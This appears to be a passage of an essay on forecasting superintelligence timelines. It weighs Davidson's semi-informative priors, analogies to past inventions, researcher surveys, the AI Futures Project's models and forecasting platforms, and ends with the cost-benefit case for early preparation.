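A commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that there was no clear first trial, so a probability for it means nothing. Davidson treats the method as a way of spreading probability over the total effort AGI might need, and doesn't claim there literally was a first trial. But the commenter has identified the weak point, since the first-year chance matters more than any other input and nobody can observe it.

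The method is even harder to apply to a species jump. The 70 failures were failures to build human-level AI, and hardly anybody was trying to go so far beyond it. If human-level AI has to come first, its absence is enough to explain why no greater mind exists, and the failures are weak evidence about how long the later step would take. Forecasters might disagree about whether to start counting in 1956 or on the day human-level AI arrives.

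### Counting effort instead of years

If we start with a 20% chance that success is impossible, then after 70 years of failure the chance of success in the next decade is at most about 5%, whatever chance we assigned to the first year. This limit depends on counting each year as an equal attempt, so a year in the late 1950s, when a few dozen people worked on AI, gets the same weight as a year in which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

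If the total work done so far doubles every five years, it quadruples in ten, so the next decade will contain three times as much work as all previous years combined. A forecaster who counts each year as one attempt will add ten attempts to the previous 70, while one who measures attempts by the amount of work will conclude that most of them are still to come.

Davidson tried this by treating each fixed percentage increase in an input as one attempt. His middle estimates for AGI by 2036 were:

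| What counts as an attempt | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% |
| A percentage increase in total researcher-years | 8% |
| A percentage increase in computing power | 15% |

Using percentages also allows for discoveries getting harder, because each further 1% takes more work than the last. Davidson combined several versions, starting with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, though he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He deliberately left out most of what people know about AI. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone in and that AGI hadn't arrived. That person wouldn't know that AI systems can now prove major theorems.

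Effort could grow much faster if AI systems do the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulates whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power and human labour. In the model, this requires AI systems to take over more research tasks and to use less computing power on the tasks they already do, and rapid progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. The acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. Even if acceleration greatly increased the number of attempts, it wouldn't guarantee a design for a greater mind.

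### What people knew before earlier inventions

A forecaster could also look at how long other inventions took. The most useful comparison is between cases where people knew different things beforehand.

| Invention | What people knew | What experts said | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Birds fly | In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years | The brothers flew in 1903 |
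| Fusion power | The Sun runs on fusion, as Arthur Eddington proposed in 1920 | In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion power within two decades | No commercial plant by 2026 |
| Nuclear chain reaction | A theory, but no known example | In 1933, Ernest Rutherford called the idea of power from atoms "moonshine" | The first reactor ran in 1942 |
| Laser | A theory from 1917, but no known example | In the early 1950s, two senior colleagues told Charles Townes that its forerunner, the maser, wouldn't work | The maser worked in 1954 and the laser in 1960 |
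| Perpetual motion machine | The laws of thermodynamics rule it out | In 1775, the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals | Nobody has built one |

An example in nature doesn't guarantee quick success. The Sun holds its fuel together with its enormous gravity, which no power plant can copy. Even its core produces only about 280 watts per cubic metre, so a copy of a piece of the core would make a poor power station. Engineers knew that fusion was possible but had to find a different way to do it.

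A missing example needn't cause a long delay either. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of Rutherford's remark and soon thought of the chain reaction. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could split more atoms, and the reaction would grow. He didn't know of any element that behaved this way, and some of the candidates he considered turned out not to. Late in 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split, and within four years there was a working reactor. Natural reactors had formed in Gabon about two billion years ago, but nobody found their remains until 1972.

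Birds showed that flight was possible before anyone built an airplane, and human brains show that human-level intelligence is possible. We have no such example of a mind far beyond humans. We also have no theory of how one would work, whereas Einstein's equations described the process lasers use before anyone built a laser. But no known law rules out such a mind the way thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion.

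The chain reaction between 1933 and 1938 is probably the closest match in the table. Szilard knew what would follow if some element released enough neutrons, but not whether any did. Similarly, people know what would follow if each generation of AI could design a sufficiently better one, but not whether any system can keep doing so. The greater mind is still harder to forecast, because Szilard could measure neutrons and test the elements one by one, while nobody has a test that would identify a mind so far beyond ours.

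The unfinished search for a room-temperature superconductor may be a fairer comparison. Physicists discovered in 1911 that some metals conduct electricity without resistance when very cold. No accepted theory rules out a material that does this at ordinary temperature and pressure, but nobody has produced one in more than a century of trying. Somebody might make one next year, or there might be no such material.

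Searches like this rarely appear in lists of inventions, because people mostly remember the ones that succeeded. Suppose that 10 out of 100 ambitious projects succeed, and that people remember nine of the successes but only nine of the 90 failures. Half of the projects they remember succeeded, although the true rate was one in ten. The same bias affects which predictions become famous. People still quote Rutherford's remark because he was wrong, but few quote an expert who correctly dismissed a machine that is now forgotten.

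Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn other metals into gold. It was possible, but their methods could never have done it. In 1980, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues turned bismuth into gold with a particle accelerator, though the tiny amount they made cost far more to produce than it was worth.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Published forecasts don't specifically cover a mind as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs. Most stop at human-level AI, and those that go further use milestones that are less demanding or less clearly defined.

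*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey to address the later step. In October 2023, they asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and how likely AI was to become "vastly better" than humans in all professions after that. The median answers to the second question were 10% within two years of that point and 60% within thirty years. In 2016, the thirty-year figure was 50%.

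"Vastly better" could mean a gap like the one between dogs and humans, or it could mean a system that does human jobs much faster and with fewer errors. The question concerned professions that humans already have, so it left out anything we can't conceive of. It also specified no particular design. Respondents had to imagine that somebody had already built machines better than human workers, then guess what would follow.

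Turning these answers into a date requires knowing when the first machines would arrive. The combined forecast gave even odds that they would arrive by 2047. If the 60% applies whenever they arrive, the chance that they come by 2047 and vastly better ones follow within thirty years is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. But when Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the year with even odds was 2116, so the thirty years would end in 2146 instead of 2077. The two goals are nearly the same, so much of the difference probably comes from the wording. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when such machines would arrive.

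The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about something closer to a jump between species, though the question concerned AI's impact rather than its intelligence. It used Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave an 11% chance that AI's impact would reach level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave 8.5%. A mind far beyond ours could have such an impact, but a huge number of human-level systems could too.

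### The AI Futures models

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed model of the step. In the model, a superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, which can be much less than the gap between dogs and humans. The model begins with an AI that can replace all of a company's programmers. The next stage is an AI as good as the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the project calls research taste. After that, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers.

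In the fastest simulations, research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and superintelligence arrives within months of full research automation. In others, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence first requires more computing power. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the project gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated programmer within one year, and 60% within three.

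The model includes no design for a superintelligence. It assumes that research produces better designs at a certain rate and that enough research will produce the ones needed. The project says that only some of the model's numbers come from data and the rest are guesses. It also describes the conversion from skill at AI research to skill at everything else as very rough. That conversion matters most for a jump like the one from dogs to humans, since a system could be brilliant at improving software and still have no ideas beyond ours.

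The project's dates have moved back and forth:

- In April 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028.
- In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that the team now expected superintelligence in 2034.
- In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that an impressive new model led him to cut the length of task it would have to handle from three years to one.
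- In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected an AI that makes human researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029.

The last change followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. These dates show how sensitive the method is to a few months of evidence, although they refer to different milestones and so aren't revisions of a single forecast. Forecasters should revise their views when the evidence changes, and the project does check its record. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the speed in the project's 2025 scenario.

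They also said that their forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. In terms of the three factors, this assumption leaves out most of the doubt about whether people would choose to build what they could. A forecast of what will actually happen has to include that doubt.

### Forecasting groups and platforms

Sentinel, a group of forecasters that monitors large-scale risks, gave a range of 2028 to 2050 and a median of 2039 for the arrival of an AI "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". The forecasters assumed no catastrophe and no slowdown by governments or companies. A reader asked for a more concrete definition, since "much better" could mean almost any margin. The question also called for a year, which leaves little room for the answer "never", and it didn't specify the AI's design.

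Metaculus asks forecasters how much time will pass between a weak form of AGI and superintelligence. Its superintelligence only has to match or beat the best humans at every task that people could do in 2021, so it could be much closer to humans than humans are to dogs. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes the platform's definition of AGI as both too strict and too loose. The definition requires skill with robots, which a brilliant research system might lack, but doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific insights. 80,000 Hours adds that people who forecast on Metaculus seem unusually interested in AI. Questions like these also don't specify a design, since any system that passes the test would count.

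An answer to one of these questions can't replace a forecast of a species jump. If a forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2039 and, if it does, a much greater mind has a 40% chance of following by 2050, the chance of both is 20%. The published forecasts don't include an estimate for the second step, the 40% in this example.

### Two conclusions from the same ignorance

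Some people expect the lack of a design to mean a long delay, because nobody can finish a machine before working out how to build it. Others say that nobody can rule out a short delay, because the missing idea could come at any time.

A long expected wait for a design is compatible with a substantial chance of a short one when the uncertainty covers a very wide range. Suppose, to use arbitrary numbers, that somebody thinks a design is equally likely to be 5, 50, 500 or 5,000 years away. The average wait is almost 1,400 years, but there is a 25% chance that the design will arrive within a decade.

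Those who expect a long delay are right that most undiscovered things stay undiscovered in any given decade. A short deadline also requires many things to go well, with little time for failures and fresh starts. But the lack of a design doesn't by itself show how long the delay will be. Wilbur Wright knew more about flying machines than almost anyone, yet he overestimated the wait for his own invention by 48 years. A search by machines might also produce a working system before anyone understood its design.

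A short delay can't be ruled out, but that is true whether its probability is 0.1% or 30%, so it doesn't help a forecaster choose between them. A short delay before a room-temperature superconductor can't be ruled out either. Anyone who claims that a short delay is likely needs evidence about the missing steps, such as a test that detects progress towards a greater mind.

There is more of this evidence for human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues say that the architecture of such a system is "more concrete than ever (but not certain)". They say progress after that could plateau near the human level or keep accelerating. They also warn that when growth might be exponential or faster, small differences in assumptions lead to such different futures that a mean or median may not help much with decisions.

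### Preparing for something unlikely

Preparing for an event can be worthwhile even if it probably won't happen. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would prevent a tenth of a $1 trillion loss if a dangerous mind appeared in the next decade. It would save $100 billion in that case, so it is worth its cost if the chance of such a mind appearing is above 1%. A forecaster who started with a first-year chance of 1/300 gets 2% for the decade and should fund the programme, while one who started with 1/1000 gets 0.7% and shouldn't, although both think the event is very unlikely.

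People may also have to start preparing long before such a mind becomes likely. If it takes ten years to develop a way to control it, waiting for a finished design could leave too little time.

But a large possible loss is not evidence that the event will happen, and it can't justify every precaution. If people can imagine as large a loss as they like, they can seem to justify acting on even a one-in-a-billion chance. People who propose a precaution also have to show that it would work, which is difficult when nobody knows the design, because a safeguard for one kind of system may be useless for another.

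The best early measures therefore cost little and would be useful with many different designs. Genewein and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI research AI systems do and how much they improve their successors. These records would help whether progress accelerated or stalled, and would replace some of the guesses in models such as the AI Futures Project's.
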